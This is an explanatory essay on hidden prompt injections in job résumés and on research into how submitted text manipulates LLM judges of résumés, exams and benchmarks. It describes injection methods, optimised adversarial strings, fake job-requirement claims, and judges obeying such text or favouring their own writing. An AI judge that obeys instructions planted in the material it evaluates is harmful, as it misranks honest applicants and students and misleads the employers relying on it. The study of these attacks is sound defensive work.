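Greenhouse, a hiring software company, reported in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025) that 41% of 1,200 American job seekers admitted to using prompt injections, which it defined as hidden text designed to get past AI filters. Of the rest, 52% said they were considering it. But Greenhouse told the Times that only 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup told the newspaper that it finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI.

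| Source | Whom or what it counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Résumés held by hireEZ, 2019–2025 | Hidden text that appeared intended to manipulate | 1% |
| The Star, quoting Greenhouse | Résumés reviewed in early 2025 | A "trick" | 1% |
| The Star, quoting ManpowerGroup | Résumés scanned with AI | Hidden text | 10% |
| Greenhouse | US hiring managers | Having caught a hidden prompt in a résumé | 22% |
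| Greenhouse | US job seekers | Admitting to the use of hidden text | 41% |

The hiring managers' 22% is consistent with the 1% figure. If one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text, a manager who inspects 25 has a 22% chance of finding at least one that does.

The 41% of job seekers who reported using hidden text is harder to reconcile with a rate of 1% of applications. Someone who tried the trick once, on any website, counts the same in a survey as someone who always uses it. But if the 41% sent about 41% of applications, a 1% rate would mean that they used hidden text in only about one application in forty. That seems too rare, because a person who has doctored a file will usually send it more than once. Some respondents probably understood the question more broadly than Greenhouse intended and counted visible keywords or a chatbot's rewriting, so I would be slow to treat the figure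 as a measure of hidden text. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in alarm about fraud, and its announcement recommends identity verification as part of the solution.

Dodds (2025), in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?*, reported that ManpowerGroup's 10% applied only to résumés in the company's new AI system, and that the share among all its résumés was probably in single digits. Hidden text can also be innocent, and Zhang and colleagues found decorative lettering and fragments of watermarks among their false alarms. But the first, cruder stage of their software flagged only about 2% of résumés, so innocent text is unlikely to explain the whole gap between their figure and ManpowerGroup's. ManpowerGroup may attract different applicants, or its system may check places that theirs did not.

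### The summer of 2026

Duke publicised the study in July 2026, and over the following weeks people argued publicly about hidden prompts. A hiring manager's post about instructions in tiny white text in applicants' résumés went viral. The recruiter Deepali Vyas responded in a column for the business magazine Inc. that she did not blame the candidates (excerpted in MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners*, 2026). She argued that employers had built systems that reward people for knowing how to talk to machines.

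In September, Business Insider reported complaints from executives who had found hidden prompts in job applications. Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, had discovered about 1,500 hidden characters in an application for a legal and compliance job. He compared the tactic to jumping a queue. The head of Zerolook, a Swiss flight-search start-up, had checked about 70 résumés from applicants for engineering jobs. One contained a hidden plea telling the AI that the applicant's livelihood depended on its help. The applicant had relevant experience, but the company barred them from applying again, according to 김 (2026), in *흰 바탕에 흰 글씨” 이력서에 아예 ‘AI 비밀 메시지’ 넣어…채용담당자들 ‘발칵’*, a Korean summary of the Business Insider article.

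Sarah Franklin, the chief executive of the HR software company Lattice, was not surprised that applicants had gamed the screeners, since overwhelmed employers often send them a form rejection or nothing at all. Flanagan (2026), in *Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, blamed the screening tool, arguing that it was never really evaluating anyone if it follows instructions in the document it is assessing.

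That argument is strong for commands, but it doesn't apply to data injection, which made up most of what Zhang and colleagues found. The case for sympathy is also incomplete. An employer's silence may explain why an applicant cheats, but when interviews are scarce, the cheating may take one from another applicant who received the same silence.

Employment lawyers focused more on the risk to employers than on the ethics of applicants. *AI Prompt Injections*, a briefing by the law firm Mintz, opened with the case of two lawyers fined by a Brazilian court for hiding instructions to the court's AI tools in a petition. The firm advised employers to look for hidden text, question their software vendors and keep people in charge of hiring decisions. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) gave similar advice and noted that the risk extends beyond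 hiring, because an employee could hide instructions in a workplace complaint that an AI tool will summarise.

### Motives and skill

Applicants give much the same reasons as they did when screeners used keyword search. "People just want to get their foot in the door," a corporate recruiter told Firsthand in 2009. Tom Oliver, 23, who used the ChatGPT command that the British recruiter found, told the Times that an applicant just needs "that first chance". He saw nothing wrong with using the command. Another applicant, technology consultant Fame Razak, reasoned that if recruiters could use AI to screen résumés, he could use it too.

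Applicants also hear that hidden prompts work. One graduate told the Times that she sent about 60 ordinary applications and received one interview, then sent about 30 with hidden prompts and received six. Razak had five invitations within days. The Ohio blog repeats a Reddit user's story of getting an interview in less than 24 hours, but questions whether the hidden prompts helped. The same doubt applies to all these stories, because the graduate's second batch went out later, when employers may have been hiring more, and people who hid a prompt and heard nothing have less reason to tell a reporter.

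Specialists disagree about how likely hidden prompts are to work. Neil Gong, a researcher on the hireEZ study, says that such attacks would have been "completely effective" a few years ago. Max Leaming, who heads data science at ManpowerGroup, told Dodds that the chances had been reasonable two years earlier and were now very slim. Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, could not name a legitimate tracking system on which a hidden prompt would work. He also thought that an applicant would need to know the employer's criteria in detail for the prompt to succeed, and could then simply tailor the résumé instead.

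The penalty depends heavily on who finds the text. Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, catches a candidate almost weekly and rejects every one. The recruiter who caught Oliver phoned him, and they had what he described as "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh", but Oliver didn't get the job. The same recruiter said some managers consider the trick a stroke of genius. Applicants can't know in advance which kind of manager will read their résumé. Peditto advised that a good candidate who tries the trick probably throws away an interview, while a candidate who knows their résumé is too weak might as well try it. The theory predicts the same, since weak candidates have the least to lose.

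Very little of this takes technical skill. Researchers have developed attacks in which an algorithm searches for the text that most reliably steers a particular model, often producing strings that look like nonsense to a person. Zhang and colleagues found no such attacks in their data, where every instruction was in readable English. About 60% of the résumés with instructions combined several familiar techniques, perhaps in the hope that one would work.

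Many applicants seem to copy their prompts. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms* lists three prompts from a Reddit user who reported landing three interviews. One is identical to an example that Zhang and colleagues took from the hireEZ résumés, and another to a prompt that ChatGPT suggested to the graduate in the Times article. Oliver got his prompt from TikTok, and free templates are also available.

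Some applicants may not know that their résumés contain hidden text. Tianlong Chen, another of the study's researchers, told Kingery that these applicants might have used a template that already had it, and that his team did not assume bad intent. Leaming suspects that recruiters and services that send out résumés add some of the hidden text, since recruiters earn money when a candidate is hired.

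## How far can submitted text move a language model judge?

Researchers can find out whether hidden prompts work by giving a judge the same résumé with and without the added text and comparing the verdicts. Applicants' stories can't show this. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that changed the verdict as the attacker wanted. Published rates range from almost zero to 100%, depending on the judge, what the attacker knew, how much work went into the text, and what the researchers counted as a success.

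### An answer that ignores the question

The best-known result comes from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever anyone asks it. The test used AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests for which a judge, itself a version of GPT-4, compares each answer with one from GPT-4 and picks the better. No human would prefer the constant text, because it answers none of the requests.

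The first constant answers praised themselves and won less than 1% of comparisons. A later one imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt, so that the judge mistook part of the submission for the surrounding prompt. Its win rate was 59.5%, or 76.8% after AlpacaEval's correction for judges' preference for long answers. The correction is meant to stop developers from winning by padding, but it raised this score because the answer was short. A search program then made random changes to extra text at the front of the answer and kept the ones that helped. This brought the corrected win rate to 86.5%, when the best verified entry from a real model had 57.5%.

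The attacker in this experiment knew the layout of the judge's prompt and could query the judge repeatedly, but had not seen the test questions. The search used ten questions from a public dataset. Keeping the exact wording of the prompt secret would probably not have helped much. With a small open model, Llama-3-8B, as the judge, Zheng and colleagues tuned their text on reworded versions of the prompt, and it still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original wording. They did write separate versions for two other benchmarks with different layouts. One won 83.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard-Auto, and the other averaged 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, both slightly or clearly above the best real models. (Models in training have also stumbled on near-empty answers that a judge rewards, without anyone writing them.)

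### Four words, or twenty tokens

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, studied an attacker who has no access to the judge. They used a small open model, FlanT5, as a stand-in for the judge and searched for a short phrase that would raise its scores when added to any machine-written summary or line of dialogue. Adding four words raised the average overall score of the summaries from 3.73 to 4.74 out of 5, and that of the dialogue from 2.93 to 4.63.

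Phrases found in the same way had little effect when FlanT5 compared two texts instead of scoring one, raising a text's average chance of winning from 50% to between 51% and 57%. Raina and colleagues suggest that a phrase can exploit an oddity in how a model scores a single text, but that in a comparison the phrase has to work against whatever text it is paired with.

Comparison does seem to protect a judge against a general-purpose phrase, even when the judge scores about as well as it compares. When FlanT5 judged how well a line of dialogue continued the conversation, its scores and comparisons matched human ratings about equally, but the phrase raised the average score from 3.02 to 4.32 and the chance of winning only from 50% to 54%. For the overall quality of summaries, its scores matched human ratings much less well than its comparisons did, so poor scoring could explain the gap there.

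The phrases also affected models that were not used in the search. They raised dialogue scores on Llama-2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, but had mixed results on summaries and less effect on the stronger models' ratings of overall quality.

Comparison offers much less protection when the attacker has a copy of the judge. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) attacked two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Mistral-7B, that judged which of two answers was better. For each of 20 questions, an algorithm tuned about 20 tokens of added text, using the judge's internal calculations to find the most useful changes. The judges chose the attacker's answer 88% to 93% of the time, compared with roughly 10% for OpenChat and 20% for Mistral when the added text was a handwritten compliment.

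Much of the handwritten text's success depended on the order of the answers. In one test with Mistral as the judge, it succeeded 18.8% of the time, but the judge chose the attacked answer in both orders only 0.2% of the time. With the tuned text, the judge did so 79% to 87% of the time. The tuned text was still sensitive to the number of competing answers. On one question, text that Shi and colleagues tuned on groups of four answers succeeded at least 98% of the time in groups of four or fewer, but 79% of the time in groups of five.

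Dana has no copy of the hospital's judge, so she could not do any of this, but a developer whose benchmark uses an openly available judge could.

These three experiments are now mostly of historical interest. The GPT-4 version that produced the 86.5% result dates from November 2023, the other judges were GPT-3.5 or small open models, and developers have released several generations of models since. AlpacaEval 2.0 was already nearing its ceiling in October 2024, when the leading unverified entry had a length-controlled win rate of 78.5% against its reference answers. Newer judges may have the same weaknesses, but the old percentages can't establish that they do.

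### Hidden text in résumés

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, ran the experiment closest to Dana's case. They asked each judge to rate 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They then hid text in the profiles and counted any rise in the rating as a success. They tested one kind of instruction injection, which told the judge to favour the candidate, and two kinds of data injection, which added either keywords from the advertisement or invented work experience. A fourth kind of text combined instruction and data injection by falsely stating that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements and telling the judge to pass everyone.

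| Judge | Instruction | Hidden keywords | Invented experience | False job requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.6% | 82.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini, minimal reasoning | 92.3% | 93.7% | 97.1% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning | 20.6% | 9.1% | 16.6% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.6% | 6.6% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.0% | 13.5% | 28.9% | 33.0% |
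| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 8.3% | 19.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% | 49.0% |

Hidden keywords, the method real applicants seem to prefer, were the weakest or nearly the weakest on every judge. On most judges, they raised fewer than one in seven ratings.

The largest difference in the table is between two reasoning settings of GPT-5 Mini. Submitted text swayed the model about 95% of the time when it did almost no reasoning before its verdict, and about 20% of the time when it reasoned at length. Mu and colleagues suggest that the GPT-5 models' weakness may come from safety training that focuses on harmful outputs, since a favourable résumé rating is not harmful in itself. That explanation fits poorly with the drop to 20%, because changing the amount of reasoning does not change a model's training. Too little reasoning seems the likelier cause, although the study didn't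 test GPT-5 itself at a higher setting.

These rates may overstate how often a real applicant would succeed. Some of the hidden text used the exact name of the judge's top rating, which Dana would have to guess. The judges also received the hidden text directly, but a hospital's software might lose it while extracting or sorting the file. And because a judge's verdicts vary, it can raise its rating of a résumé that hasn't changed, and the success rate doesn't correct for this.

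The measure also lowers success rates by counting candidates whom the judge already rates a strong match, since their ratings cannot rise. In a comparison of 463 pairs without attacks, one 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rated 34% of candidates strong matches, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave that rating to 1%. If the DeepSeek model gave that rating equally often in the attack tests, no attack on it could have succeeded more than about 66% of the time. The false job requirements succeeded 53% of the time, which would be about four-fifths of that maximum.

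Mu and colleagues also checked whether the attacks promoted people who clearly should have failed. Three people with experience of technical hiring rated 61 pairs and unanimously rejected 19. The judges rated about 5% of these as potential or strong matches without an attack, and 42% with one, averaged over all judges and methods. Nineteen is a small sample, but this result is better evidence of harm than the overall rate, which also counts promotions that some human recruiters would have agreed with.

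Both defences in this study made the judge reject more honest candidates. One was a sentence in the prompt telling the judge to reject anyone who tried to cheat. The other was extra training on general conversations, in which the model learned to notice instructions that did not belong in the material. On average, the sentence cut the success rate of cheating by 10 percentage points, the training by 15, and the two together by 26. But the share of honest candidates accepted fell from 46.2% to 33.7% with the sentence, 35.9% with the training, and 26.8% with both, which is 42% fewer honest candidates than with no defence. Part of the apparent protection may therefore come from the judge being stricter with everyone. The sentence had almost no effect on the false job requirements, which succeeded 80.9% of the time without it and 80.7% with it.

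### Exam graders in 2026

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested somewhat newer judges. They had five models use the teacher's marking criteria to grade 100 real student answers to each of 30 exam questions. The imagined attacker was a student who did not know the questions, the criteria or the model, so the same text was added to every answer. An attempt succeeded if the answer received a higher mark with the text than without it.

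Researchers tried three methods of influencing language model graders through submitted text. In the first, they wrote instructions by hand. In the second, another language model wrote the instructions and revised them over several rounds, using the marks one of the graders gave to practice answers. In the third, they added a long series of invented examples in which poor answers received full marks. The average success rate across all models and methods was 56.9%.

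Success rates differed greatly from that average for some graders. Handwritten instructions succeeded on every answer when the grader was Llama-3.1-8B, and on 84% to 91% of answers, depending on the subject, when it was Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 they succeeded less than 10% of the time, and in some subjects they lowered the average mark. Claude's resistance did not extend to the invented examples, which succeeded on up to 72% of answers in one subject.

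A success rate also leaves out how far the mark moved, which Li and colleagues measured as a share of the full range of marks. With a warning about manipulation in the grader's prompt, the invented examples still raised 73% of GPT-5 Mini's marks and 84% of those from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The average mark rose much more for Qwen, by 40% of the range compared with 12% for GPT-5 Mini. A rise of 12% of the range could lift a student over a pass mark if the answer without the invented examples was close to passing, but it would not be enough to pass a blank answer.

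### Why the rates differ so much

Bigger models are not reliably safer. Zheng and colleagues found that their handmade constant answer worked on GPT-4 but won less than 3% of comparisons when Llama-3 was the judge. They suspect that the Llama models were worse at following instructions and so less easily misled by them. After the automated search, the text won about 95% of comparisons with both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) reports that persuasive wording raised the scores of wrong maths solutions by up to 8% on average, and that larger models were not much better at resisting it. In the exam study, however, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the worst results against handwritten instructions. A more capable judge may be better at recognising a manipulation, but it is also better at understanding what the manipulation asks for. Which effect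 is stronger seems to depend on the judge's training and on how much it reasons.

Optimising an attack helps a lot when the attacker can see what works. The search added more than 90 points to the constant answer's win rate on Llama-3, and Shi and colleagues' optimised text beat handwritten text by about 70 points. But in the exam study, the model that revised its own attacks did worse than the handwritten instructions. Li and colleagues think this is because a mark alone doesn't indicate why an attempt failed. Applicants usually get less feedback than a mark, and often none.

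The findings on pairwise judging seem to conflict because the studies tested different attacks. A phrase meant to work on every text gained little in comparisons, while text tuned by an algorithm to one question and one judge gained a great deal. The constant answer beat a pairwise judge in another way, by interfering with the layout of the comparison. Switching from scores to comparisons therefore protects an operator better against a copied phrase than against a determined developer.

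Protection also depends on the operator's prompt, so two companies using the same model could get very different protection. In the résumé study, the added sentence about cheating cut the average success rate on GPT-4o Mini from 39% to 12%. On GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it cut the rate only from about 91% to 46%. A warning's position may also matter. Li and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, in Qwen3-4B. A warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to a planted instruction by 54.5%, while two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%.

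Some of the variation comes from how the studies measure success. Llama-3.1-8B appears in both the résumé study and the exam study. A direct instruction raised 18% of its résumé ratings and 100% of its exam marks. The two studies used different instructions, but they also used different scales. An exam mark can rise by a single point, while a résumé rating has to rise a whole level out of three. *LongPIBench* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting an attack as successful only if the model does the particular thing the attacker wanted. It also records how often this happens without an attack. In one of its paper-review tests, simple injections succeeded every time, compared with a rate of only 3% without an attack. They succeeded between 34% and 79% of the time when a small DeepSeek model was summarising emails.

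### Few tests on current models

There is little research on attacks, and it lags well behind the models. Al Masoud and colleagues, who screened 863 works and reviewed 45 in detail, describe dedicated studies of judges' security and robustness as scarce. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports success rates of 25% to 46% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both more than two years old by then. The exam study is the most current, but its graders were the smaller or mid-sized models in their families, and their developers have since released newer ones. High rates on small or older models therefore do not establish the rate on the best judges available today. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate on two methods does not establish it either, because the third method succeeded against that model more often.

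Judges' resistance may improve, because developers now train models to resist injected instructions and some operators use committees of judges instead of one. But an employer with thousands of résumés to read has a financial reason to use a weaker model, or to run a good one with little reasoning. GPT-5 Mini went from resisting most of the résumé attacks to failing nearly all of them when only its reasoning setting was lowered. Future tests on frontier models may therefore be a poor guide to how a cheaper screener will perform. Mu and colleagues advise organisations to test the model they use, and the effect of one added sentence on GPT-4o Mini suggests they should also test it with their own prompt.

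## Can an applicant gain by rewriting visible text to suit the judge?

Dana could lose the job if a recruiter finds hidden text in her résumé, but rewriting the visible text carries no such risk. She could ask a chatbot for a clearer version and send it the same evening. If the hospital's screener runs on the same model as her chatbot, that could also help her, because judges often give higher marks to text from their own model.

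Self-preference is the tendency of a judge to rate text from its own model above equally good text from elsewhere. It is hard to measure because a strong model that usually picks its own answers may be picking the better ones. As a remedy, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes comparing the judge's scores for its own text with scores from outside judges.

### Author or style?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made a comparison of this kind with eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question with the authors' names hidden. For each answer, the researchers calculated

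D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

A positive D means that the answer's own model placed it closer to first. D averaged 1.22 places and was positive for all eight judges, from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect, so hiding them does not remove it. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody yet knows whose rankings were more accurate.

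A judge that gets a maths problem wrong may also fail to notice the error in its own answer, but it might miss the same error in anyone's answer. To separate this from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and checked whether the judge still voted for it. Over 37,448 comparisons, mostly with older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after they accounted for such errors.

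These results are easier to reconcile if style is the main cause. A model that writes thorough, tidy answers may also score such answers highly, whoever wrote them, which would produce a positive D without any special treatment of its own work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models choose story elements from a fixed list of sentences. Self-preference disappeared once they controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little to tell the choices apart.

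Dana benefits from a familiar style whether or not the screener can recognise its own writing.

### One person, two summaries

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested self-preference on 2,245 real résumés that people had written before language models were common. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had nine models each write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the document. Each model then saw its own summary and the original for the same person, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

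The researchers report the percentage of times the model chose its own text minus the percentage of times it chose the human's. For GPT-4o, the difference was 98 points, so it picked its own summary about 99 times in 100.

However, the models had read the whole résumé and often added degrees or languages that the applicant had left out of the summary. The judge saw only the summaries, so it may have been rewarding the extra facts. Xu and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which each model could improve the wording of the original summary but not add or remove claims. That version is the closest test of what Dana would be doing.

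In both versions they also estimated what the gap would be if the two summaries matched on length, sentence structure, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé.

| Judge | New summary, raw gap | New summary, adjusted | Polished summary, raw gap | Polished summary, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 82 | 79 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 94 | 68 | 88 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93 | 67 | 91 | 63 |
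| Llama-3.3-70B | 96 | 79 | 93 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 96 | 78 | 79 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 72 | 91 | 64 |

Even with the smallest adjusted gap for polishing, 47 points, the polished version was chosen about 73 times out of every 100 and the original about 27. Three much smaller models had weaker preferences or none.

The adjustment controls imperfectly for quality because it relies on countable features of the prose. Two summaries can match on word length and tone while one is much clearer than the other. Xu and colleagues also had people compare summaries for three of the judges, and those judges consistently chose their own version even when the people preferred the original. That is better evidence of bias, though it rests on only three raters per comparison, with 30 pairs each. The raw gap is more useful for Dana, since she gains whether the screener favours the new version for its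 clarity or its familiarity.

Some of the polishing also slightly changed what applicants claimed. For example, one applicant's "proven ability" to build rapport with clients became a "proven track record" of strong client relationships.

The large gaps don't show that each judge favours its own text in particular, because the alternative was always human writing. When Xu and colleagues compared text from three of the models, the adjusted gaps for new summaries ranged from 16 points in favour of the judge's own text to 18 points against it. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and in the polishing test it preferred both other models' versions. Much of the advantage over human text therefore probably applies to machine-written prose in general.

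To see how this could affect a shortlist, the researchers gave a judge five people's original summaries and a machine-written version of each, and had it choose four of the ten. They repeated this 30 times in each of 24 occupations. They report that users of the judge's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. But these figures are the machine-written share minus the human-written share. If these are shares of the four places, a 60-point gap means that machine-written summaries took 3.2 places on average and human-written ones took 0.8, so the machine-written version was four times as likely to be chosen.

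Xu and colleagues then tried two remedies. Telling the judge to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text reduced the adjusted gap from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o, from 79 to 30 for Llama and from 72 to 60 for DeepSeek. Adding two very small Llama models and taking a majority vote reduced the gaps to 30, 23 and 29 points, respectively.

Two coin tosses in place of the small models would have cut GPT-4o's gap from 82 to 41 points, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself make the vote the better remedy. Random votes dilute any preference, including one for better candidates. Both summaries in each pair described the same person, so the experiment can't show whether the panel would still pick the stronger applicant.

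### When every applicant uses a model

In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) studied applicants who all use AI. They took ten job advertisements and 50 CVs for each, half closely matched to the job and half more loosely. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate and were told not to invent anything. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, producing 414,000 evaluations.

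When the judges read only the letter, they broadly agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below. When they also read the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points, and the judges agreed much less about which models wrote best.

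Self-preference was then more noticeable. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average, and GPT-5 mini scored its own 0.19 points above. So the judges favoured particular writers, and most also slightly favoured themselves. Neither effect seems to depend on identifying the author, because measurable features of the text explained the scores almost as well as the writer's identity did.

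All of these effects are small compared with the difference between candidates. With both documents, the better-matched candidates averaged 4.83 and the others 2.71, a difference of 2.12 points.

Small differences can still change a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues counted how many of each judge's top 25 candidates for each job, ranked on CVs alone, dropped out of the top half once letters were added. When everyone used the same writer, about two did. In the worst combination, with all the stronger candidates using Llama-3.1-8B and all the weaker ones using DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 dropped out. Real applicants would not divide so neatly by writer, so the usual effect should be smaller.

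Which judge was most neutral depended on what the judges read, so an employer might not avoid the problem by choosing a neutral one. When the judges read only letters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least affected by the choice of writer and Gemini 3.5 Flash the most. When they also read the CV, Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least affected and DeepSeek V3.2 the most.

Pagan and colleagues say the results are unfair to people who can't pay for a better model and must run a small one at home. This part of their argument is weak because the big chatbots have free versions. The finding about small models is sound, but it probably applies to few applicants.

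### Choices and scores

Both studies found that the choice of writing tool can change a judge's verdict on the same applicant, and some judges in each study preferred another model's writing to their own. But both studies drew their résumés from the same public collection, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for other applicants.

The effects look far larger in Xu and colleagues' study, partly because they compared machine writing with human writing, while Pagan and colleagues had no human letters at all. The measures also differ. If a judge scores one version a tenth of a point higher every time, it will choose that version every time, so a tiny difference in scores can produce a gap of 100 points in choices. (Pagan and colleagues cite the 67% to 82% range as how often judges chose their own text. Those numbers are gaps, and the corresponding frequencies are about 83% to 91%.)

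Xu and colleagues' judges also read only the summaries. In the other study, the best writers' advantage shrank by about three-quarters when the judges could read the CV, and much of a polished summary's advantage would probably disappear too. Dana should therefore expect restyling to help more if the hospital ranks many similar applicants than if it checks each one against a fixed list of criteria, where no wording will persuade a careful screener that she knows Python.

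### Length and confidence

Applicants may be tempted to write more. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*) had four judges compare summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When they held all summaries to nearly the same length, the slightly longer one won 57%. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with ranking 1.31 places better out of eight.

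Longer text often contains more information, though, and a judge should reward that. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of information by testing answers with added filler and answers with part cut off. Every judge correctly preferred the complete answer to the shortened one. With filler, three judges favoured the longer version, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no preference for length among 21 judges on one benchmark, but warns against extending the result to other tasks. Adding a relevant fact is therefore safer for Dana than padding, which could count against her with some judges.

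A confident tone seems to help applicants only slightly. All nine of Pagan and colleagues' judges scored assertive letters higher when given only the letter, but a letter one standard deviation more assertive than average gained about 0.11 points. When the judges also had the CV, the gain fell to 0.05 points, and one judge scored assertive letters lower. Similarity to the job advertisement had a much larger effect, at 0.83 points for the letter alone. Some of that effect must reflect real suitability, because an honest letter from a well-matched candidate will resemble the advertisement anyway.

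### Is good writing evidence of ability?

An employer might reasonably object that none of this is a fault in the judge. Clear writing is useful in most jobs, and someone who takes care over an application may take care over their work. Clear writing also makes other abilities easier to see, as in Dana's rewritten line about database reports. Xu and colleagues cite a study by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, which found that software help with résumé writing increased hiring.

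This is a good defence of clarity, but a weaker defence of using polish as a signal. Tailored proposals on Freelancer.com lost their value as a signal once software could write them, and polished résumés have the same weakness. From a chatbot's polish, the hospital can infer that Dana has used a chatbot, which is a useful but common skill.

Pagan and colleagues' scores support this reply. The better-matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than the others on CVs alone but 1.89 points higher on letters alone, because the letters made everyone look good and raised the weaker candidates more. Adding a letter to the CV raised the average score of the better-matched candidates by 0.63 points and that of the others by 0.76. The writing models also adapted to weak material. Their letters for the better-matched candidates resembled the CV slightly more than the advertisement, while their letters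 for the others resembled the advertisement more.

A polished summary may still win Dana an interview, at least until her rivals polish theirs. (One proposed response, the two-ticket scheme, has the employer polish every résumé itself and consider both versions.)

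## What happens when many applicants manipulate at once?

A sentence addressed to the screener probably helps Dana less once her rivals use one too, as is the case with a polished summary. Most experiments can't test this because they manipulate one submission at a time. Baxi and colleagues varied the number of manipulated résumés in a pool of ten.

They took a real advertisement for an IT support job that asked for five years' experience, and had a model rank ten synthetic résumés from best to worst in a single prompt. In an equal pool, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In a mixed pool, five candidates had ten years and five had five. The researchers then added one of two short texts to a résumé. One praised the candidate, and the other commanded the model to put the candidate above everyone else. Neither added a qualification. The average number of places gained by a lone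 manipulator was:

| Who manipulated | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in an equal pool | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| A stronger candidate in a mixed pool | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| A weaker candidate in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The average starting place in a pool of ten is 5.5, so nobody can gain more than 4.5 places on average in an equal pool. DeepSeek came close to that limit with either text. GPT-4o-mini mostly ignored praise but often obeyed the command. (One of its figures may be wrong. Praise improved a candidate's place in only 7.4% of trials in the equal pool, and no candidate can rise more than nine places, so an average gain of 0.6 would require nearly every success to be a jump from last to first.)

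### Weaker candidates who overtook stronger ones

DeepSeek's response to the command was stronger than Baxi and colleagues suggest when they say weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. The average place of five candidates in a pool of ten is eighth at worst, so an average gain of 6.5 places put the weaker candidates at about 1.5 or better. A candidate with half the experience of five rivals usually finished first or second.

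The command raised the ten candidates by an average of 4.2 places in the mixed pool, slightly more than in the equal one. The stronger candidates gained less only because they started nearer the top. In the other three combinations of model and text, differences in quality reduced the average effect, as the researchers say. The DeepSeek result still weakens the case for raising the cutoff to offset manipulation, because that works only if the boost is limited.

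An employer might accept some of these reversals, since all the candidates met the advertised minimum and the study measured quality only by years of experience. The study also covered one job and used two models that are now well behind the best available, so its percentages may not carry over to a current screener. Still, a sentence with no information about the candidate should not have decided the order in any of these pools.

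### Ten places for ten people

As more résumés in the equal pool contained the added text, each manipulator gained less. With DeepSeek, both the average gain and the share of manipulators who rose approached zero once about eight of the ten résumés contained it. GPT-4o-mini showed the same pattern when the added text was the command. Baxi and colleagues say screening becomes more resilient when manipulation is common.

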